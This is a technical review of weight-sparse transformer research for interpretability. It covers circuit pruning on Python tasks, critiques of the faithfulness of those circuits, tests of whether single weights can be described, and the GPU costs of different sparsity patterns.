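They also tried an older method, which learns which weights to remove by adding a smooth penalty for nonzero weights. In a small language modelling test, its loss was slightly higher than the main method's at every level of sparsity.

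Because the training program fixes the number of nonzero weights, researchers can widen the network without adding more of them. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, each neuron takes input from all of them, compared with about 20 in a model of the same width where only 1% of the weights are nonzero.

### The activation limit and the bigram table

Gao and colleagues added a mild form of activation sparsity to limit how many nodes can share a concept on one token. At several points in each layer, including the neurons and the queries, keys and values, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. A moderate limit gave smaller circuits at a given loss, but stricter limits eventually worsened the trade-off between circuit size and loss.

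The limit applies only to what each part reads from the residual stream and writes to it, not to the stream itself. Even so, the stream's values became more concentrated in a few channels as the weights became sparser.

The other addition is a dense bigram table, which holds one score for every pair of tokens. Much of next-token prediction depends on knowing which tokens usually follow which. In Python, for example, a full stop often follows `self`. Gao and colleagues added the table because a sparse model would otherwise have to use some of its few connections to memorise such pairs. The model looks up the row for the latest token and adds it to its final scores for the next token.

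With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in some of the sparse models. But each entry just represents how much one token raises or lowers the chance of another coming next, so the table lowers the loss without making the model much harder to interpret.

Two smaller choices also favour readability. The attention heads have size 16, far below the 128 common in large models. Gao and colleagues had the impression that the smaller size made heads more monosemantic, though it suits GPUs less well. They also changed the normalisation step. GPT-2 subtracts the average of all channels from each one, which would shift a channel away from zero. Their version only rescales the channels, so a channel at zero stays at zero and can still mean "nothing here".

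### Finding a circuit by switching nodes off

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of their 20 Python tasks, all of which have two possible answers. In one task, the model has to determine from a file's name whether the program should open it for reading or writing. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set, which should be followed by `.add`, or a string, which should be followed by `+=`.

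The search gives each node a switch m, which is either 1 or 0:

value used = m × (actual value) + (1 − m) × (average value)

The average comes from ordinary code rather than the task's prompts. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token, so a circuit can't use different nodes for different examples.

A model has far too many nodes for anyone to try every combination, so Gao and colleagues trained the switches. Each switch depends on an adjustable number τ, and is on when τ is above zero. Training looks for the values of τ that minimise

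task loss + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where a larger c produces a smaller circuit. A tiny change in τ usually doesn't flip the switch, so the ordinary calculation gives no hint about which way to move it. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the switches strictly on or off when running the model, but calculated the changes to τ as if each switch were a smooth curve.

After training, the program rescales the final scores, because the probabilities from a heavily cut-down model are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this rescaling is justified in general. The program then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit has a task loss of exactly 0.15. The search is sensitive to its settings. The team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task, and the first runs generally gave poor results.

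The penalty counts nodes, although the reported circuit size counts edges. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to remove edges directly, but removing nodes takes less computation. The search also tends to keep a few nodes that hardly matter, and they deleted these by hand in the circuits they studied closely.

### Closing a string with the right quote

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It comes from a model with 118 million parameters, including those that are zero. According to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, this model was trained slightly differently from the later ones.

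The token embeddings put single quotes in one residual channel and double quotes in another, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains. Two neurons in the first MLP then combine these channels into two more useful signals:

| Token | Quote detector | Quote-type classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |

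In layer 10, one attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote-type classifier as its value. The query at the end of the string is a constant positive number, so it matches the opening quote much better than the other tokens. The head then copies the opening quote's value to the end of the string, and the model predicts a double quote if that value is positive or a single quote if it is negative.

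Suppose the match score is 8 for the opening quote and 0 for each of 19 other tokens. The attention weight on the quote is then e⁸ / (e⁸ + 19), or about 99.4%, so the tokens in between have almost no influence. (These scores are illustrative.)

Six of the nine edges are in the MLP. The other three are in the attention head, where they produce the key and value and write the result. The query needs no edge because it is constant. Gao and colleagues checked this by fixing the query at one value for all kinds of code, not just this task, and the model's average loss rose by only 0.000026.

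They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing on other inputs. In ordinary code too, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero outside strings. But they chose this channel because it was a good example, and some other nodes in the circuit are not monosemantic.

The two MLP signals, the query-key channel and the value channel have only 41 edges in total, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the connections, without first choosing a task. That would be a considerable advantage, because researchers who must start with a task can only find behaviours they already thought to look for.

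### Counting brackets, and two ways to fool the model

In the second task, the model has to finish a list. After `values = [5, 3` it should write `]`, and after `values = [[5, 3` it should write `]]`. The circuit for this task comes from a model with 475 million parameters, again counting the zeros.

The embedding of an open bracket writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, an attention head adds these together in a single value channel, which works as an open-bracket detector. The head's query is close to zero, so all its match scores are nearly equal and it gives every token so far the same weight. Its output is therefore an average:

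depth signal ≈ v × (number of open brackets) / (number of tokens)

where v is the detector's value on an open bracket.

The model still has to turn this gradual signal into a choice between two answers. A head in layer 4 does so with an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the real tokens for attention but has no value to contribute. If the depth signal produces a match score a and the sink has score s, the share of attention that goes to real tokens is roughly

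eᵃ / (eᵃ + eˢ)

With s = 10, a score of 5 gives a share of 0.7% and a score of 15 gives 99.3%. The head is therefore almost inactive for a flat list and strongly active for a nested one, where it raises the probability of `]]`.

An average of this kind is a poor measure of nesting. It also depends on brackets that have nothing to do with the list, and on how long the text is. The table shows what follows if v is 1 and the threshold for writing `]]` is 0.08 (both numbers are invented for the example):

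| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |

Both tricks worked when Gao and colleagues tried them. When they put the comment `# Don't get distracted: [` above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made nested lists longer, up to about 70 elements, the depth signal weakened and the model began to close them with one bracket. The second trick worked on the complete model as well as on the extracted circuit.

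These are the most convincing results in the paper, because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes on new kinds of prompt.

The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse models. They also found that sparse and dense models perform poorly on largely the same tokens, and that their losses on individual tokens agree about as well as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. Dense models therefore plausibly count brackets in a similar way. But Gao and colleagues didn't trace the dense circuit, and a different counting method could also get worse as lists grow.

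The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quote circuit. Its simplified version has seven nodes and four edges, partly because Gao and colleagues reduced it by hand. For example, they removed another attention layer that strengthens the depth signal and scaled up the original signal instead. This substitution raised the loss by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they set the layer's contribution to zero, so the layer seems mostly redundant. But the circuit's main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to find this circuit without starting from the task.

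The researchers only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. When the program creates the variable, one attention head copies the variable's name onto the token for its starting value, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it.

Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and Gao and colleagues chose these tasks because they looked simple.

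### Circuits about 16 times smaller

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuits in a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. The ratio was similar whether the circuits had to be very accurate or only fairly accurate.

The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Ablating only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

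The average is a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n circuit sizes. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges it is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 370. This keeps one very large circuit from dominating the result, but it gives less weight to the tasks where the circuits are hardest to read.

The 16-fold figure also depends on what counts as a part, because the search can only keep or drop individual neurons and channels. A dense model may carry out an equally simple procedure along directions that span many neurons, which would make its circuit look large. So the result shows that sparse models are easier to understand in terms of individual neurons and channels, but not necessarily that their procedures are simpler. A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but raised doubts about whether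 the pruning method finds the computation the model actually uses.

Gao and colleagues then varied the number of nonzero weights and the total number of parameters separately. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size. A model is on the plot's frontier if no other model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
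| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Worse | Better |
| More total parameters, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Better |
| More training data | Better | Usually worse |

Making the weights sparser lowers capability but improves interpretability, while widening the whole network improves both. The models compared had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals from roughly ten million to a billion.

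A model can improve by gaining parameters that are all zero, for two reasons. First, the extra parameters allow more choice in where to put the nonzero weights, and their positions also carry information. The positions of one million nonzero weights can encode about 4.7 million bits if there are ten million places to put them, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. Second, the same number of connections is spread over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer of them and is less likely to serve several purposes.

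Even on the frontier, most circuits were much larger than the two above. Gao and colleagues plot average sizes of roughly 500 to 4,000 edges, compared with nine for the quote circuit. A person can't take in a circuit with a thousand edges at a glance, even if a dense model would need 16,000 for the same task.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the exact values of nodes mattered, by replacing every node in a circuit with a version that could take only two values. A node that is simply on or off is easier to explain, because there is no need to account for how strongly it responds. Many circuits still worked after the change. Models with more total weights generally did better on this test, as they had on circuit size. Having more nonzero weights also helped, even though it had made circuits larger, so a model with smaller circuits isn't automatically more interpretable in every respect.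 The results were noisy, however, and a node can be understandable without being binary. For example, one node in the bracket circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one.

### What single weights do

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters across all the text a model handles.

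Researchers set nonzero weights in the MLPs of one of OpenAI's sparse models to zero, one at a time, and noted where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given these places and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. For example, a function might return true whenever the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word.

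To test a description, they removed the weight at every token except those where the description was true, then at every token except those where it was false. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the description is true reduces that increase to 0.0002, those tokens account for 80% of the effect. If keeping it only where the description is false leaves an increase of 0.0009, those tokens account for 10%. A description passed if the first percentage was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It also had to be false for at least half of all tokens, because a description that is always true would account for the whole effect without explaining anything.

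| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, because they share the same architecture and training text. OpenAI's model may have an advantage over both, since patterns in code could be easier to describe than patterns in English.

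Part of the gap arises because single weights in dense models rarely have much effect, which leaves little to explain. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still did better. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable description.

This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual connections more meaningful, and it doesn't depend on Gao and colleagues' choice of tasks or on their search for circuits. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed the stricter test. Even a description that passes only identifies when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases or how it works with other weights.

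### How far the method reaches

The largest obstacle is size. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Because the training takes so much computation, Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way, and they have also begun linking sparse models to existing dense ones. In a summary of the work, they say their main hope is to build one fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3 (2020), and learn general lessons from it. They think patterns found in such a model might also appear in larger dense models, so researchers would know what to look for.

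Sparsity also hasn't removed polysemantic nodes. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They offer two possible reasons. The models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, whereas a typical SAE has millions of features. If so, wider models would help. Or a little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be useful, in which case training would keep producing it at any width. They suggest that expert sparsity might help by letting a model have more total weights without entangling them.

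The evidence also comes from a narrow range of behaviour. All 20 tasks are choices between two tokens in short pieces of Python, and most depend on a definite rule of the language. Much of what people want to understand in a language model, such as whether it is being deceptive, has no such rule. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even in the best case, and that researchers would need other AI systems to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, and removing connections would not make those behaviours easy to explain.

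## Whether weight-sparse circuits describe the model

A small circuit is a good explanation only if the full model works the same way. Gao and colleagues' search might instead find a small network that happens to give the right answers once most of the model is removed. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Jacob Drori found that the search can produce circuits that look sensible but don't match what the model does.

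### Repeating the experiment on English text

Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on about two billion tokens of simple English stories. Each model had two layers, and the sparse ones kept between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights. The tasks used ordinary sentences instead of code:

| Task | Example | Were the sparse models' circuits smaller? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose "he" or "she" | "when leo ran to the beach, he" | Yes |
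| Match a pronoun to the first of two names | "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him" | Yes |
| End with a question mark or a full stop | "why do you want that key?" | In two of the three models, and by less |

This mostly confirms Gao and colleagues' main result on a different kind of text. The comparison was rougher than theirs because Drori's models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

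But a search for small circuits can also create behaviour that the complete model lacks. Suppose two nodes affect a choice between two answers, where a positive total favours the first answer and a negative total the second (the numbers are invented):

| | Node A | Node B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male name | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Female name | −4 | +4 | 0 |

The complete model gives both answers equal probability because the effects of nodes A and B cancel. If the search removes node B, the model with only node A gives a probability of about 98% to the first answer after male names and to the second after female names. A model with thousands of nodes has an enormous number of node combinations in which a search could find accidents like this.

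### Where the circuits and the model disagree

Drori also tested a nonsense task, in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" if the name in it was male and "when" if it was female, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The stories give a model no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy.

The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But the 30-node circuit for the nonsense task is still small, and someone who saw only its size and accuracy could easily mistake it for a discovery about the model. Running the same search on a nonsense task gives researchers a baseline for judging how small a real circuit has to be.

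Another circuit left out an important step. To choose between "he" and "she", the complete model uses an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the sentence mostly reflects the name. The circuit therefore shows how the model could use the name but omits the attention step that locates it.

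Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. In one circuit, a node at the output of an attention layer tracked the gender of the first name, but in the complete model its value at the end of the sentence didn't depend on that name. Another node separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. A third was positive on male names before pruning and negative on female names after it, which is a smaller change because the node distinguishes the two groups either way. A node's value depends on all its inputs, so removing most of them can change what it represents.

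The last test asked whether circuits and model agree on new kinds of sentence. In the two-name task, Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Two rules work equally well on such sentences, but they disagree when the genders match:

| First name | Second name | Right answer | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
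| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

The complete model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong when the genders matched, which means they followed the second rule.

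The model may contain both rules, with the first usually prevailing. These circuits would then be real parts of the model but leave out the more important part. Including sentences with matching genders in the search would expose this particular mistake, but researchers can only include cases they have thought of.

### How normalisation can help a circuit cheat

Before a transformer computes its final scores, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by its overall size:

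normalised stream = h / √(average of h² over the channels)

Pruning removes most of what the network writes to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the division enlarges what remains. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.3 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream's overall size is 1. The total signal is 3. If pruning leaves one of these nodes and reduces the overall size to 0.1, the signal is 0.3 / 0.1, which is also 3. One node now appears to do the work of ten. (These numbers are again invented.)

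To prevent this, Drori ran the complete model first, saved the number it divided by at each step, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. They handled sentences with matching genders better in the model with 3,072 channels but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model with 1,024. He had tuned the search only once for each model and task, so luck may explain part of the difference. Either way, fixing the normalisation didn't make the circuits reliably faithful.

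### What this means for the original circuits

Drori concludes that the results show the pruning method is flawed but have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. He proposes next finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.

Drori also removed nodes differently from Gao and colleagues, which may matter. He set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. He later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value that may not be neutral for a given component. Drori's examples therefore show what this kind of search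 can do, but they don't directly show that the quote and bracket circuits are wrong.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits describe the model. The circuits are necessary for the tasks, so the search isn't just picking nodes that the model ignores. But a necessary node can still have a different role in the complete model than in the circuit. The result with long lists in the previous section is better evidence, because the complete model made the mistake predicted from the bracket circuit. That result supports only one circuit, though, and the search produced circuits for 20 tasks.

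In a related check, Drori ranked nodes by how much removing them hurt the complete model and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined did poorly. However, many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, and Drori suspects they merely keep the network's values in their normal range. He doesn't consider this check conclusive.

### Stricter tests of faithfulness

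Gao and colleagues accept that they will eventually need some form of causal scrubbing. To test their quote circuit this way, researchers would copy the quote-type signal from one double-quoted string to another, and replace the values of nodes outside the circuit with values from unrelated code. Neither change should affect the answer.

Replacing a node's value with one from unrelated code is a harder test than holding the node at its average. Suppose a model answers correctly when its score is positive, the circuit contributes 0.8, and a supposedly irrelevant node is equally often 1 and −1. Holding the node at its average of 0 leaves the score at 0.8, so the answer is always right. With values from unrelated code, the score is equally often 1.8 and −0.2, so the answer is wrong half the time.

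Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully meet this standard. For some tasks, values with the same meaning were interchangeable. But in early experiments, giving the irrelevant nodes values from other texts was alone a much harder test than their own, which uses averages. They argue that averages are still reasonable because putting a network into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than help it. That is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance, but less reassuring for a search that tries many combinations and keeps the best, since it can select the rare cases where the unusual state helps.

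These tests also raise problems for circuits from ordinary models. Variengien applied causal scrubbing to a well-known GPT-2 circuit, which he and colleagues had found, that identifies the recipient in a sentence with two names. The scrubbed model kept only about 22% of the original preference for the right name, although the measurements were very noisy. He still thought the circuit was probably one of the best short descriptions available, but concluded that many other paths through the network also mattered. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* finds that the faithfulness scores of three published circuits depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation.

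A comment on Drori's post proposes an adversarial test that targets cancelling nodes. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep. An optimisation program then searches for the combination of other nodes to remove or leave running that makes the loss as high as possible. In the earlier two-node example, the program would leave node B running, and the circuit would stop working. The program must use the same combination for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in each text.

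*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this idea to split a dense model's weights into simpler components. It uses both random and adversarial ablations because there are too many possible combinations to test them all. According to the post announcing the work, the adversarial ablations were important for identifying which components affected the output, and this casts doubt on circuits from most other methods, which don't use them.

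### Testing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid much of this problem in their single-weight study. They remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the model running, so they don't need to search for a combination of nodes that works on its own.

Their test is also hard to pass by chance. It allows a description to be true for at most half of all tokens, and a random description that broad would account for only about half of a weight's effect, short of the required 75%.

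The study used two of Drori's story models, one sparse and one dense. Reliable descriptions of single weights were about six times as common in the sparse model, so sparse training made them easier to describe, even in a family of models where pruned circuits could be misleading.

The rates quoted for this work depend on how many new samples of text a description must pass on. The 15.0% and 9.6% given earlier for the sparse models are based on descriptions passing reliably on ten new samples. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which corresponds to passing on a single new sample. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the overall rates in its results.

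The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing that model moved some rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but sparse models always did better than dense ones, so the comparison is more trustworthy than any single rate.

Some weights fail because the descriptions are too simple. One weight in OpenAI's quote circuit matters in particular places inside an open string. No description based on the current token alone could capture this, but one that also checked up to eight earlier tokens passed easily. The descriptions can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person", so the method may miss weights with a clear purpose.

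Examining single weights can also show more than examining a whole neuron. In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights raise its value on those verbs, while others lower it on similar verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Labeling the neuron "speech verbs" would leave out the weights that lower its value.

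### A language model with known parts

Researchers rarely know the right answer when they test an interpretability method on a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small model that partly solves this problem by allowing more direct checks of the methods. The model uses activation sparsity instead of weight sparsity, so it doesn't settle whether Gao and colleagues' circuits are faithful.

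The model has five layers and 256 channels, and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight with the largest values stay active on any token:

MLP(x) = W₂ TopK(ReLU(W₁x))

TopK sets all the other neurons to zero, so the output is the sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

To measure whether the neurons were meaningful, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe 100 neurons, then tested the descriptions on new passages. Predictions based on the descriptions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same loss scored 60.5%, and one with the same number of neurons as the sparse model scored 66.7%, so the gain came mainly from sparsity rather than width. The sparse model was wider, however, with eight times as many neurons as the dense model with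 the same loss.

They also looked for circuits that predict the last word of 16 sentences. In 15 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the complete model's probability for the right word, and the median was 12. But removing those neurons had very different effects:

| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Probability with only the circuit | Probability after removing the circuit |
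|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

All probabilities are given as percentages of the complete model's. Three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model can predict it almost as well without them, because other neurons can produce the same prediction. An explanation based on those three would be accurate but badly incomplete. These circuits are easier to find than Gao and colleagues', since each has to work for only one sentence and includes MLP neurons but not attention. Drori's concerns also apply here, because Korznikov and colleagues set the neurons outside each circuit to zero.

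The known neurons are more useful for testing sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, with the correct number of features both in total and active at once. They compared it with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The average similarity between each neuron's output vector and the nearest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder also did better when its sparsity differed from the model's, so its advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the same form as the MLP. Evidently, an SAE can reconstruct activations well using features that differ from the parts the model uses.

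In a final experiment, a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons was trained to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 sparse neurons, and one combined body parts, time expressions and other unrelated patterns. The superposition hypothesis predicts this mixing when a network has too few neurons to give each concept its own, and here the concepts came from real text instead of an artificial task. However, ordinary dense models learn directly from text rather than by imitating a sparse network, so they may not be compressed versions of one.

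## Which patterns of zeros run fast on a GPU

Even if weight-sparse circuits describe their models faithfully, the models need far more compute than dense ones. This is largely because GPUs can save time on only some patterns of zeros, and the scattered zeros in Gao and colleagues' models are among the hardest to exploit.

### Why 99.9% zeros doesn't mean 1,000 times the speed

A matrix with one nonzero weight in a thousand needs only a thousandth of the multiplications. But a program that fetches only scattered weights usually can't use the GPU's tensor cores, as Gao and colleagues explain in their hardware appendix. Hazy Research (2024), a Stanford group that writes fast GPU code, calculates that a program uses at most 6% of an H100 while its tensor cores are idle.

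Suppose the dense multiplication takes N operations and a fraction p of the weights is nonzero. Counting only arithmetic, and using the H100's speeds per second for the tensor cores and for its other units,

dense time = N / 989 trillion

scattered time = pN / 60 trillion

The two are equal when p = 60/989, or about 6%.

| Nonzero weights | Best possible speed, compared with dense |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 times |
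| 6% | 1 time |
| 1% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 61 times |

So the limit for a matrix with 99.9% zeros is about 61 times the dense speed. The actual speedup is smaller because the program also has to store the position of every nonzero weight and look up the matching input. Gao and colleagues found that scattered multiplication became faster than dense only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Counting only the arithmetic, it should be six times as fast as dense at 1%, so the overheads must have cancelled nearly all of that speedup. If they slow the multiplication by the same factor at 0.1%, the sparse matrix would run about ten times as fast as the dense one.

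Newer chips have probably made scattered zeros less competitive. Hazy Research (2025) reports that the tensor cores on Nvidia's B200 are 2 to 2.5 times as fast as the H100's. If the B200's other units were no faster than the H100's, the theoretical break-even would fall from 6% to between 2.4% and 3%.

### Training is harder still

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications of about the same size. The first computes the layer's outputs, the second passes the error back to its inputs, and the third computes how each weight should change. The first two use the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies two dense matrices, the layer's inputs and the errors in its outputs. Even if the first two took no time, training would be only three times as fast.

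In principle, the program could calculate changes for the nonzero weights alone. But Gao and colleagues' method lets a zero weight become nonzero again if its change is large enough, so the program needs the changes for the zero weights too. They think it may be possible to estimate which weights will return, or to update the choice of nonzero weights only occasionally.

The optimiser's state is also dense, because AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. A model with a billion weights needs two billion of these numbers, even if only a million weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably worse.

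Selecting the largest values is also slow, and the program does it for the weights after every training step and for the activations every time the model runs. PyTorch's standard method sorts the numbers. Gao and colleagues got large speedups by instead guessing a threshold, counting how many values exceed it, and adjusting the guess until the count is right. An approximate selection would be even faster, and the model seems to tolerate one until the last few training steps. But one approximate method damaged training because it divided the weights into groups that lined up with the rows of the matrix.

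Gao and colleagues did not use their fast sparse code for training because it would have meant reorganising their software in ways that slowed down experiments.

Their estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more compute covers both training and running a model, and compares a sparse model with a dense one of similar capability, not of the same size. In an invented example, a sparse model with a billion weights, a million of them nonzero, predicts text as well as a dense model with five million weights. If the chip processes the zeros too, the sparse model needs 200 times as much computation per token as the dense one. If the chip processed only the nonzero weights, the sparse model would need less arithmetic than the dense one. The estimate doesn't separate the work wasted on zeros from the capability lost by removing connections, so it is hard to tell how much hardware that skips zeros would help.

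### Could another chip close the gap?

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. Moving weights in tiles wastes memory bandwidth on zeros, so a sparse chip has to send each nonzero weight separately to the arithmetic unit that needs it. Since that weight may be anywhere in memory, the chip needs wiring from every memory location to every unit, which takes up space that could hold more arithmetic units. Dense chips can use a grid in which each unit passes numbers only to its neighbours, which fits far more arithmetic into the same area.

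The argument is convincing about operations per second on a given area of silicon, but it doesn't establish the total computing time. If the extra wiring left a sparse chip with only a tenth of a dense chip's arithmetic speed, but the sparse chip did a thousandth of the multiplications, it would still process a matrix of the same size in a hundredth of the time. Whether it would also be faster than a dense chip running an equally capable dense model depends on how many nonzero weights the sparse model needs. Gao and colleagues don't estimate how much space the wiring would take.

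The argument also assumes that nonzero weights can be anywhere in the matrix. Hardware is much simpler when the zeros must follow a pattern.

### Two zeros in every four weights

The finest pattern that Nvidia's tensor cores support is 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two weights in every group of four consecutive weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two along with their positions, so it can pick out the matching inputs and skip the rest. For example, it stores the group 2, 0, 0, −1 as the values 2 and −1 and the positions 1 and 4. With 16-bit weights, this takes 36 bits instead of 64.

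2:4 sparsity can at most double the speed of a matrix multiplication. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.7 times on three generations of GPU, using 8-bit numbers. The speedup also depends on how many tokens the GPU processes together. On a B200, *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports nearly double the speed for large batches but sometimes a slowdown for small ones.

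Qin also timed complete versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on an H100. The 2:4 versions had been retrained on 13 billion tokens to recover their accuracy.

| Model | Prompt tokens read per second | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 41,400 | 60% |
| 2:4, 16-bit | 40,700 | 62% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 58,900 | 57% |
| 2:4, 8-bit | 74,600 | 61% |

The differences in maths scores are too small to be reliable. 2:4 sparsity made the model 27% faster with 8-bit numbers but didn't help with 16-bit numbers, where switching the dense model to 8 bits worked much better. Qin concludes that 2:4 sparsity is worth adding only once the model uses the fewest bits per number that the chip supports.

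The retraining matters because removing half the weights from a finished model severely damages it. Without retraining, the 8-bit model's maths score in Qin's test fell from 55% to 3%. Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *SlideSparse* that 2:4 pruning reduced the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, from 54% to 15%. They instead removed only two weights in every eight, a pattern the hardware doesn't support directly. Their program spreads the six remaining weights over three groups of four, each of which fits the 2:4 rule. The chip then processes 12 positions instead of eight, but at double speed, so the work takes as long as six would at normal speed. The calculated speedup is 8/6, or 1.33 times, and they measured about the same.

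Training with the pattern is also awkward. The zeros must lie along the dimension over which the chip sums products, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that backpropagation uses the transpose of the same matrix. A matrix with two zeros in every four entries along its rows may have no zeros in some groups of four along its columns, so its transpose may not fit the pattern.

The pattern hasn't become popular, even though every generation of Nvidia GPUs since 2020 has supported it. In 2026, the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed support for it because few people used it.

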